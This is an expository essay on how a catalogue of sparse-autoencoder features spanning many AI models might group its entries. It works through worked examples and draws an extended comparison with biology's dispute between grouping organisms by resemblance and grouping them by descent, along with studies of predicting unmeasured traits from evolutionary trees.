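# How a catalogue of learned features across AI models should group them

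## Features, dictionaries and the idea of a catalogue that covers many models

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They usually describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as a curve in an image, French text, or a security hole in code. Since 2023 they have extracted millions of candidate features and published them in searchable catalogues, almost always one model at a time. Nobody has settled how to arrange a catalogue that covers many models so that someone with a new model could look up in advance which features it probably has.

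### Neurons, directions and superposition

A single neuron sometimes represents a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves of one orientation and to very little else. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These have no hidden property in common. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In language models, neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be the exception. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

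Most researchers no longer require a feature to be a single neuron. If a layer has n neurons, its activations are a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. A clean neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along one axis. This is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence, but there may be features that don't fit it.

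Directions also explain the cat-and-car neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for a huge number that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons if the features overlap somewhat, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always active, but stored more than two when the features were rare.

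Rare features can share a space more easily because they seldom fire together. If five features have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, one that fires with strength 1 will also register as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. A small negative bias and a cut-off at zero remove these false readings. This correction fails only when several overlapping features fire at once. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

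### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If a model stores features this way, somebody has to recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the equations, which in slightly simpler notation are:

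f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder E scores it against M units called latents, where M is much larger than n. The function σ sets low scores to zero, which leaves the sparse code f. Each column of the decoder D is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these columns weighted by f. The terms b and c are constant offsets. The loss L penalizes reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀, the number of active latents, with λ setting the penalty per active latent.

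In a toy case with two neurons and three latents, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores an activation by its dot product with each direction, the offsets are zero, and σ keeps a score only if it exceeds 1.5. The activation (2, 0.1) scores 2, 0.1 and 1.28. σ keeps only the first score, so f = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 0). The squared error is 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.11. The third latent scores 1.28 mainly because its direction overlaps with the first. Without the cut-off, all three latents would be active, the reconstruction would be (2.77, 1.12), and the loss would rise to 1.94.

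Versions of the method differ mostly in σ and in the penalty. Bricken and colleagues set negative scores to zero and penalised the sum of the code's entries instead of the number of nonzero entries. Some other versions keep only the k highest scores, and others, such as McDougall and colleagues', learn a separate threshold for each latent.

A dictionary is the full set of latents with their directions, and it can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

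A latent is only a candidate for a feature, and the size of the dictionary affects which candidates appear. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents from the same model, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode readable text. A catalogue has to list some number of base64 features, even though it isn't obvious which dictionary has the right number.

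### What a catalogue entry holds today

The main public catalogue is Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions from about forty models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A typical entry shows the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, a short label, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the share of tokens on which it fires.

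Language models write most of the labels. A program collects the texts that most activate a latent and prompts a model to describe what they have in common. To score a label, McDougall and colleagues give a model the label and a shuffled list of texts, and the model has to pick out the ones that activate the latent. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warns that the strongest examples can mislead, so Neuronpedia also lets users try a latent on their own text.

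A real entry helps show how far to trust a label. For latent 16 at layer 16 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists three automatic labels: "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized letters", and "names or identifiers". These overlap, but they imply different predictions about when the latent will activate. German capitalises every noun, so a page of German would activate a capital-letter latent constantly and a story-character latent hardly at all. The promoted tokens, which include "twimg", "noqa" and "ISNI", don't show which label is correct. Some entries, such as Neuronpedia's page for latent 2 at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, have no label.

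An entry also gives the user a way to intervene. Since a latent has a direction d, an experimenter can steer the model by adding a multiple of d to its hidden state h, so that it continues from h + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Qwen model that switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired and found latent 6159, which represents Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. In a second case, they activated latent 36398 to push a modern Chinese story into a classical style. The team chose both cases as illustrations, so the success rate of steering can't be estimated from them.

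The number 6159 identifies a latent only within its own dictionary. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* gives an entry's address as its model, autoencoder and position in the list, in that order. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* adds that each autoencoder covers a single layer, and the numbering restarts with each one. In Gemma-2-2B, latent 2000 at layer 2 has the label "mathematical variables and symbols associated with equations and inequalities", while latent 2000 at layer 3 has a label about statistical modelling and Gaussian distributions. Both labels are mathematical, but the shared number is a coincidence. The list of similar latents on these pages also compares a latent only with others in the same dictionary.

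*Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, with a separate autoencoder for every layer and two settings for each. That comes to 544 dictionaries and about 37 million latents, and the numbering doesn't connect a Chinese-text latent in one dictionary with its counterpart in the next. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 3 models, is a partial exception. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat models by adjusting the finished dictionaries of the corresponding base models, so latent 500 in the chat version started out as latent 500 in the base version and can still be compared with it.

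Pooling the existing suites wouldn't produce a shared catalogue, because their makers used different methods. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five suites that differ in their training text, the parts of the model they cover and the choice of σ. Preprocessing varies too, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Llama Scope and the two Gemma suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 require the user to centre and rescale the activations first, and Qwen-Scope's makers filtered out unusually large activations without giving the threshold. Differences between two published dictionaries may therefore come from the models or only from how the dictionaries were made.

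### Where the cross-model idea came from

The hope for a catalogue across models is older than these dictionaries. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. The first two were that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in from one model after another. If it was mostly false, the field would have to pick a few important models and hope they stopped changing every year. They also considered intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over from one model to another.

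They acknowledged that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal", and it covered only a couple of low-level visual features. Detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which are four image classifiers of different design. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects.

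Earlier researchers had found correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues didn't think correlation was enough to show that the neurons had learned the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for whole dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures and still be different features. Olah and colleagues wanted someone to characterise several features properly, find them in many models, and then check that the weights between them also matched.

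Three years later Bricken and colleagues measured how well features match across models, in about the easiest case there is. They trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, extracted a dictionary from each, and looked for the closest match to every latent. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. That is decent evidence that the features aren't a quirk of one training run. But we can't infer much from it about models with different designs or data, and the researchers called it the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

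### Why anyone would want a shared catalogue

One reason to want a catalogue that covers many models is the cost of training dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* partly because the cost of training a full suite was holding back researchers outside industry. Templeton and colleagues explain that the cost grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and it recurs for each layer of each new model. The field can't count on large laboratories to keep paying. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team behind the biggest Gemma suites says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. If researchers could predict most of what they'd find in a new model from the models they had already studied, they could skip a lot of this work.

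The other reason is safety auditing, which means checking whether a model has dangerous knowledge or dispositions before people rely on it. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code and biological weapons. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers a public demonstration of safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model. With a shared catalogue, an auditor could start on a new model with a list of things to look for instead of tens of thousands of unlabelled latents per layer, as happens today.

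A model with a feature for deception isn't necessarily deceptive, since it needs one to follow a detective story. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features. Errors in the catalogue also do more harm in an audit than in ordinary research, because an auditor may never look for a feature that the catalogue wrongly implies the model lacks.

### Three ways to group, and three things "predict" can mean

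A shared catalogue needs a rule for when to group latents from different models. Grouping by activation similarity puts features together when they fire on the same inputs with related strength. Grouping by training lineage does so when their models inherited them from a common source, through weights, outputs or data. Grouping by functional role does so when they have the same effects on the rest of the model and on its output. Biologists had a similar long dispute over whether to classify organisms by resemblance or by descent.

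The test of a rule is whether it helps predict the features of a model that nobody has examined. This prediction can be any of three different tasks, depending on what information the person predicting has, and a rule could do well at one and badly at another.

Suppose a researcher knows only which model a new model started from, its architecture and size, and roughly what data it was trained on. The researcher can predict a list of its features, and perhaps guess the layers where they sit, but in general can't predict their directions, because a network's coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically although every direction has moved. A model fine-tuned from a catalogued one is an exception, since its directions may still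 be close to its parent's. Almost any model trained on web text will have a feature for French, so a grouping rule is useful only if it predicts a model's features better than a plain list of features that most models share.

If they can also run the new model and record its activations, without labels, they can feed the same texts to the new model and a catalogued one, fit a map between the two activation spaces, and use it to transfer the catalogue's directions. They can then score the predicted directions by reconstructing the new model's activations from them and measuring the explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured a score of about 0.77 for one Gemma Scope dictionary on the model it came from, with 38 latents active on average. Getting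 near that score would probably be a good result for a transferred dictionary of similar size and sparsity.

In the last case, the new model already has a trained dictionary that lacks only labels. The task is to match its latents to catalogue entries and predict from each match what the latent will fire on and what steering with it will do. An experimenter can easily check these predictions by testing each latent directly. But the catalogue saves the least work here, because the training is already done. The matches also can be no more stable than the dictionaries, which change somewhat when researchers retrain them on the same model with a new random seed.

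## The dispute in biology between grouping by resemblance and grouping by descent

For about thirty years from the late 1950s, biologists argued over how to classify organisms. One school, phenetics, grouped them by overall similarity, regardless of ancestry. Another, cladistics, grouped them by how recently they shared an ancestor, which cladists inferred from traits that arose in an ancestor and passed to its descendants. A third, evolutionary taxonomy, used both criteria. The argument became heated enough for historians to call it the Systematics Wars, after systematics, the branch of biology that studies the diversity of organisms and their relationships.

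Both main camps claimed that their groups would predict traits nobody had looked at yet, and the groups in a shared catalogue of features would have to do the same for AI models. The parallel is imperfect, but the biologists worked out in detail how two of the three grouping rules behave on the same data and why the rules can disagree.

### Grouping by resemblance

Most of the founders of phenetics came from outside taxonomy. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, traces the idea to three groups who published independently within thirteen months in 1957 and 1958. Peter Sneath, a bacteriologist, had sorted 38 bacterial strains into two broad groups and couldn't find a principled way to tell whether they were different species. Robert Sokal, a statistically minded entomologist at the University of Kansas, bet his colleagues that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than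 they could by eye. One of them, Charles Michener, gave him data on 122 traits of 98 bee species. Sokal's classification was slightly better than Michener's own, and the two took a couple of years to notice that the calculation had used no information about evolution.

The outsiders objected that traditional taxonomy depended on an expert's sense of which traits mattered, which nobody else could check. They also doubted that biologists knew enough about ancestry to build a classification on it. Sokal and Sneath turned their methods into a general procedure in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963) and greatly expanded it in *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973).

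The procedure started with a trait matrix, a table with a row for each organism and a column for each trait. The taxonomist then calculated a similarity score for every pair of organisms and fed the scores to a clustering algorithm, which produced a branching diagram. Sterner explains that each stage was supposed to use only the output of the previous one. A taxonomist who disliked the resulting groups could start again with different traits, but couldn't adjust a few of the existing ones. Every trait counted equally, at least on the first pass, and the taxonomist could use any trait that didn't follow logically from another.

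Suppose someone scores a lizard, a crocodile and a bird on ten traits, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The matrix is invented, but its examples are real traits.

| Number of traits | Example | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amniotic sac around the embryo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Four-chambered heart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Feathers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest similarity score, the simple matching coefficient, divides the number of traits on which two organisms agree by the number of traits scored. The lizard and the crocodile agree on seven traits, one that both have and six that both lack, so they score 0.7. The crocodile and the bird agree on four and score 0.4. The lizard and the bird agree only on the amniotic sac and score 0.1.

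A common clustering method joins the most similar pair first, then treats that pair as one unit whose similarity to anything else is the average of its members' similarities. Here it joins the lizard to the crocodile at 0.7. The bird joins them at 0.25, the average of its similarities to the two, 0.4 and 0.1. Grouping by resemblance therefore puts the crocodile with the lizard, as most people would by looking at the three animals.

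### Grouping by descent

Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, set out the cladistic approach in a 1950 book that had little influence until an English version appeared in 1966. For Hennig, two organisms are closely related if they share a recent common ancestor, however different they look. Biologists usually can't watch species descend from one another, so they have to infer ancestry from traits. Hennig's main contribution was to explain which traits are evidence of shared ancestry.

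Similarities that evolve independently are called convergence. Birds and mammals both keep a high constant body temperature, but their common ancestor didn't, so each line must have evolved the ability separately. Similarities inherited from a common ancestor, such as the mammary glands of humans and elephants, are called homology. A biologist who mistakes convergence for homology will infer a relationship that doesn't exist.

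Even homologous traits are often useless for deciding which species are most closely related. Lizards and crocodiles both lack feathers because their common ancestor lacked them, but that animal was also an ancestor of birds. The shared absence shows only that the bird's line gained feathers and the other two didn't. To find the crocodile's nearest relative, a cladist checks which animals share its derived traits, meaning those that first arose within the group under study. *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis* (Farris, 1983) presents the cladists' position as being that shared derived traits are the only available evidence of genealogy, except perhaps where someone has observed the descent directly. That exception matters more for AI models than for reptiles, because a developer who fine-tunes a model knows which model the new one came from.

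Cladists usually identify derived traits by comparing the group with an outgroup, a relative that branched off earlier. For the lizard, the crocodile and the bird, a frog can serve as the outgroup. It has no four-chambered heart or feathers, so these traits are probably derived within the group. It also has no amniotic sac, which suggests that the sac arose in an ancestor of all three animals. The sac is therefore evidence that the three belong together, but not of which two are most closely related.

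Cladists then prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, a rule called parsimony. If the crocodile and the bird are closest, each of the ten traits has to arise only once, for a total of ten changes. If the lizard and the crocodile are closest, each of the three traits that the crocodile shares with the bird must either arise twice or arise once and disappear in the lizard, which raises the total to 13. Pairing the lizard with the bird also requires 13. Parsimony therefore pairs the crocodile with the bird, and biologists now agree that this is the true relationship. The six traits found only in the bird add six changes to every tree, so they do not affect the choice, although they were the reason simple matching paired the lizard with the crocodile.

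A cladist accepts a group only if it is monophyletic, meaning it consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) contrasts these groups with two kinds that cladists reject. A paraphyletic group leaves out some of the descendants, as "reptiles" does if it excludes birds. A polyphyletic group combines lines with separate origins, such as birds and bats grouped as flying animals.

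Sokal and Sneath objected that the method was circular, since cladists used homologous traits to infer the tree and then used the tree to decide which traits were homologous. Hennig called this back-and-forth reciprocal illumination. According to Sterner, Hennig granted that it was logically circular but thought this did no harm in actual research. Parsimony is a better answer to the objection, because the count above can be done without assuming that any particular trait is homologous.

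Parsimony compares trees by how many coincidences each would require, and it treats a trait that conflicts with most of the others as probably convergent. It can favour the wrong tree when many traits converge together, for instance because two lineages took up the same way of life.

Evolutionary taxonomists, led by Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, wanted classifications to reflect both ancestry and large adaptive changes. Mayr accepted that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. But he kept crocodiles among the reptiles and gave birds a separate group of equal rank, because birds had acquired so many adaptations of their own. This approach keeps the familiar groups but relies on an expert to judge how much change justifies a separate group.

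### Which groups predict more

The idea that a good classification is predictive came into the dispute largely from John Gilmour, a British botanist whose chapter in *The New Systematics* (1940) reached many biologists. Gilmour called a classification natural if the members of each group share many attributes, so that a biologist can infer a lot about an organism from its group. An artificial classification serves a narrow purpose. For example, a gardener who sorts plants by flowering month can plan a border but learns little else about the plants. On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree, and ancestry isn't part of the definition, although it may explain why some groups are so natural. The *Obituary of J. S. L. Gilmour* connects his ideas with logical positivism, a philosophy whose proponents were suspicious of claims that nobody could check by observation.

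Sneath consulted Gilmour while working on bacteria, and with Sokal he gave the idea a statistical basis. They treated the measured traits as a sample from a much larger population of traits, which ultimately depends on the genome. If two organisms agree on 70% of a random sample, they should agree on roughly 70% of the unmeasured traits. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.14 with ten traits and about 0.014 with a thousand, so a classification should become more stable as taxonomists measure more traits.

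This is correct as sampling theory, but taxonomists don't draw traits at random. They record what they can see on the specimens they have, and it isn't clear what the full population of traits would be. If insects' larval and adult traits were samples from one population, they should give nearly the same groups. But different sets of traits have rarely given exactly the same groups, partly because different parts of an organism evolve at different rates.

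Farris made the opposing case in a 1979 paper on the information content of classifications. He argued that the most informative classification is the one that lets a biologist state the known traits most briefly, and that parsimony finds it. In the invented matrix, grouping the crocodile with the bird takes ten entries: one for the trait all three animals share, three for the traits the crocodile and bird share, and six for the bird's own traits. Grouping the lizard with the crocodile takes 13, because the three traits shared by the crocodile and bird must be listed separately for each. A short description of known traits predicts unknown ones only if the unknown traits tend to follow the same tree. Common descent gives some reason to expect this, but the brevity of the description doesn't prove it.

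A different definition of prediction reverses the result. In 1974 the statistician John Gower proposed dividing organisms into separate classes, predicting the most common state of each trait within each class, and counting the correct predictions. Of the 30 predictions for the three animals, 27 are correct if the lizard and the crocodile form one class and the bird another, but only 24 are correct if the crocodile and the bird are grouped instead. Archie (1983), in *Prediction = Parsimony or Partitions?*, argued that any definition of predictive value must take account of the hierarchy in biological classifications. Gower's count doesn't, since a set of separate classes can't record that all three animals have an amniotic sac. Farris's count is also incomplete, because it leaves out the correct prediction that the crocodile lacks feathers.

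Whether that matters depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose nobody has examined the crocodile, and a biologist has to guess its traits from one of the other animals. The lizard has only one of the ten traits, which the crocodile shares, so copying the lizard's list adds no false traits but misses three of the crocodile's four. Copying the bird's list finds all four but wrongly adds six. A safety auditor would probably prefer to copy the bird, since testing for an absent feature only takes some time. Someone who wanted an accurate overall description would prefer to copy the lizard.

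Other biologists tried to settle the matter with data. They usually tested congruence by dividing the traits of some organisms into two sets, such as larval and adult traits, building a classification from each, and measuring how well the two agreed. A group that appears in both classifications is, in a loose sense, a successful prediction from one set of traits to the other. In 1978 Mickevich compared eight methods on nine data sets and reported that the cladistic classifications agreed better. Two later studies, by Schuh and Polhemus and by Schuh and Farris, reached the same conclusion for a group of true bugs.

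Sokal and his colleague James Rohlf disputed nearly all of this. They questioned the design of Mickevich's study in 1980, and she changed some of her methods and published new results the same year. In 1981 they re-examined the data on the bugs and criticised both the design and the execution of the cladists' comparison. When they and their allies reanalysed the data, they couldn't confirm the cladistic advantage. Sokal's side was defending his method, just as Farris was defending his own, so neither side's analysis is strong evidence by itself.

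Congruence is also an imperfect measure of predictiveness. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same tree would score perfectly. Two sets of traits may agree because the same adaptation shaped both, and a method can be stable because it makes the same mistake each time. The two sides also had no common measure of success. *Information and Phylogenetic Systematic Analysis* (2015) notes that researchers in the field have defined and quantified information differently. So the argument over predictiveness ended without a clear winner, and biologists only later tested prediction more directly, by hiding known traits and trying to guess them.

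### Which objections to phenetics held up

Cladistics nevertheless won most of the larger dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when biologists today name a group above the level of species, they nearly always mean a monophyletic one. The main reason it gives is that common descent explains shared traits. If mammary glands arose once, in an ancestor of all mammals, that ancestry explains why every mammal has them. A group with several separate origins offers no such explanation. This is a good reason to prefer groups based on descent in biology, but it isn't evidence that these groups predict unmeasured traits better.

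One objection that held up was that two organisms have no single overall similarity, because the result depends on the formula. Simple matching counts a trait that both animals lack as an agreement. The Jaccard coefficient, another standard score, ignores shared absences and divides the number of traits that both animals have by the number that at least one has. On the same matrix, it gives 0.25 for the lizard and the crocodile, 0.4 for the crocodile and the bird, and 0.1 for the lizard and the bird. This now groups the crocodile with the bird, although the data are the same. If a taxonomist recorded the six bird traits the other way round, as losses (teeth present in the lizard and crocodile, absent in the bird), the coefficients for the same pairs would be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which would put the crocodile back with the lizard.

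The same choice has much larger effects on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are inactive nearly all the time. Two latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, and never on the same one, agree on 99.8% of tokens by simple matching but have a Jaccard similarity of zero. Anyone who groups features by activation has to decide how much weight to give the tokens on which neither feature fires.

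The objection about choosing and weighting traits also held up. If the matrix has n traits found only in the bird, simple matching gives a similarity of (n + 1)/(n + 4) for the lizard and crocodile and 4/(n + 4) for the crocodile and bird. A taxonomist who recorded two such traits would pair the crocodile with the bird, and one who recorded four would pair it with the lizard. Equal weighting doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide whether feathers are one trait or five. Sterner notes that Sokal and Sneath left these decisions largely to the specialist, so some of the expert judgement they wanted to remove moved to an earlier stage. Cladists have a milder version of the problem. Extra bird-only traits don't affect their tree, but counting the four-chambered heart as three traits would triple its weight.

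Retained ancestral traits misled phenetic methods in real cases too. A 1990 bird taxonomy by Charles Sibley, Jon Ahlquist and Burt Monroe relied on how well DNA strands from different species bind to each other, which gives one overall similarity for each pair of species. It placed many songbirds in a group called Corvida. Later work split Corvida into several old lineages, about as distant from one another as from the remaining songbirds. These lineages had looked like a group because they had all kept traits from the ancestor of all songbirds. But some of the taxonomy's other controversial groups turned out to be right, including the one that joins ducks and geese with chickens and their relatives.

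Resemblance can often reveal ancestry if there are many traits and most of them change at a fairly steady rate without much pressure from natural selection. In 1967 Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash built a tree from differences in a single protein, cytochrome c. The tree placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes, which they listed as an anomaly, but most later molecular studies, including the largest, have supported that placement. Biologists still use some methods that start from pairwise distances when more elaborate ones would take too much computing.

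The resistance to numerical methods did not last either. Cladists adopted the trait matrix and the explicit, repeatable procedure, and Sokal himself had helped publish the first parsimony algorithm in 1965. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein has suggested that the argument over classification stopped mattering much once researchers began drawing inferences directly from trees. If he is right, the choice of official groups mattered less than having the underlying data in a form people could use.

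### Cladistics without the assumption of ancestry

In the late 1970s and 1980s some cladists, among them Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, kept Hennig's method but stopped assuming common ancestry when they applied it, an approach called pattern cladistics. Without denying evolution, they argued that biologists who want to test theories of evolution against the pattern of traits have to find that pattern independently of those theories, because otherwise the explanation is already built into the evidence.

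A pattern cladist could work through the invented matrix without mentioning history. The lizard, the crocodile and the bird share one trait that the frog lacks, the crocodile and the bird share three that the frog and the lizard lack, and only the bird has the other six. These nested sets are the classification. Common descent would explain the nesting, but as a separate step. The groups match Hennig's and still differ from the phenetic ones, because the shared absence of a trait doesn't define a set.

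Critics replied that no observation is entirely free of theory, and that without evolution we have little reason to expect nested groups or to care about them. Pattern cladistics has few followers today, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts it as a current position within cladistics. The critics' point about expecting nested groups seems the stronger one, because branching descent produces nested traits and many other processes don't.

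The approach would carry over fairly easily to AI models trained separately, which have no common ancestor. A researcher could list each model's features and look for nested sets. Larger models might, for example, have all the features of smaller ones plus some of their own. That pattern would be useful for a catalogue even though the models inherited nothing. But a tree-building program returns a tree for any table of features, even a random one, so the researcher would first have to check that different sets of features produce roughly the same tree.

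## How well biological groupings predict traits that have not been measured

Biologists later tested prediction by hiding known traits and guessing them. They usually compared predictions made with and without an evolutionary tree, and rarely compared two complete classifications.

### What a tree adds to an ordinary prediction

Suppose a biologist knows how large an extinct primate's brain was in adulthood and wants to estimate its size at birth. The usual method is to fit a line through the species with both measurements and read the estimate off the line. A phylogenetically informed prediction starts from a similar line but adjusts the estimate for the species' position on the evolutionary tree. If its closest relatives have larger newborn brains than the line predicts, the estimate goes up.

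*Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* (Gardner, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 1,000 simulated trees of 100 species each. Two correlated traits evolved along each tree by Brownian motion, a random drift in which species become less alike the longer they have been separate. The researchers then hid one trait in ten species per tree and predicted it. When the correlation between the traits was only 0.25, the variance of the prediction errors was 0.007 with the tree and 0.03 with the ordinary line. Even when the correlation was 0.75, the ordinary line's error variance was 0.014, twice that of the tree-based predictions at the weaker correlation.

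Biologists often account for ancestry when they fit a regression line, but then predict from the slope and intercept alone, without using the evolutionary tree. In the weakly correlated simulations, these predictions had an error variance of 0.033, slightly worse than predictions from an ordinary regression line. The benefit of accounting for ancestry came from using the target species' position on the tree.

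These simulations favour the tree because the traits evolved exactly as the method assumes. The gain was smaller in real data. When Gardner and colleagues predicted newborn brain size for 45 primates in which it was already known, using the tree lowered the error variance by a third, from 0.012 to 0.008, compared with about three-quarters in the simulations.

The tree's advantage also shrinks when the target has no close relatives in the data. In simulations that predicted the traits of extinct species from living ones, the ordinary line's error variance was about 2.5 times the tree's when few species had died out, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times when many had. *Tyrannosaurus rex* is a real example. If its brain followed the pattern of non-bird reptiles, the ordinary line gives about 771 million neurons in the front part of the brain, while the tree gives 378 million, with a 95% prediction interval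 from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion. Assuming its brain followed the bird pattern instead changes the estimate more than switching methods does.

### Phylogenetic signal

How much a relative helps in predicting a trait also depends on the trait. Phylogenetic signal is the tendency of related species to resemble each other in a trait, and a common measure of it is Pagel's λ. Under Brownian motion, the correlation between two living species equals s, the share of the tree's height that represents their common ancestry before they split. λ multiplies that correlation. If λ is 1, the trait follows the tree as Brownian motion predicts, and if λ is 0, relatives are no more alike than any other two species. Researchers use the value of λ that best fits their data.

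If a biologist knows the average m of a trait and its value y in one relative, the best estimate for the target species and the share of variance left unexplained are:

estimate = m + λs(y − m)

unexplained share = 1 − (λs)²

If the relative is 10 units above average and shares 90% of its history with the target, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 9 units above average and 19% of the variance is unexplained. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is only 4.5 units above average and 80% is unexplained. A relative that shares only half its history with the target would leave 75% unexplained with λ = 1. So a close relative can be less informative about a changeable trait than a distant relative is about a stable one.

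In *Bac2Feature*, Fujiyoshi, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictability varies among real traits. They used data on 13,166 species of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), hid a tenth of the species at a time, and predicted 27 traits. For numerical traits, the correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.28 for cell diameter to 0.95 for the proportion of DNA letters in the genome that are G or C. Traits with more phylogenetic signal were easier to predict. The rank correlation between signal and accuracy was 0.73 for numerical traits and 0.95 for categorical ones. This is partly true by construction, because both reflect how alike close relatives are.

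An earlier study of 4,188 bacterial strains, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017), found a similar spread. Cell shape, spore formation and the Gram stain (a test that separates two types of cell wall) had strong signal, while pigment had little. Preferred acidity and salinity had no significant signal. Fujiyoshi and colleagues also found that preferred acidity was only loosely correlated even between very close relatives, and removed it from their tool's output.

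They also compared three ways of predicting a species' traits from its 16S rRNA gene, which all bacteria and archaea carry and which biologists use to place them on the tree. One copied the traits of the species with the most similar gene, one took the typical value for the species' named group, and one used the species' position on the tree. For numerical traits, the tree was generally the most accurate and the closest match the least. For 12 of the 16 categorical traits, the differences weren't significant. The tree gave fewer false positives, but the closest match found more of the actual traits. The comparison tested resemblance in only one gene, chosen because it records ancestry, so the results are weak evidence about the overall resemblance that Sokal and Sneath had in mind.

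### Predicting thousands of genes from one

Descent can predict many traits at once because organisms inherit a whole genome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mammals, which all have mammary glands, hair and three bones in the middle ear. A biologist who finds a new animal with mammary glands can expect the ear bones too, although making milk doesn't require them.

Langille, Zaneveld and colleagues (2013) used this idea on a large scale in *Predictive functional profiling of microbial communities using 16S rRNA marker gene sequences*. Their program, PICRUSt, uses a microbe's 16S gene to predict how many genes the microbe has in each of several thousand gene families. It finds the microbe's place on the tree, infers which genes its ancestors had, and averages the gene contents of ancestral and living genomes, giving much more weight to the closest ones.

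The researchers tested the program on 2,590 sequenced genomes by leaving out each in turn. Average accuracy was 0.95 for bacteria and 0.94 for archaea. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of sequenced relatives. Of the 40 taxonomic families with accuracy below 0.80, none had more than six sequenced members, while the 53 families above 0.95 averaged about 30.

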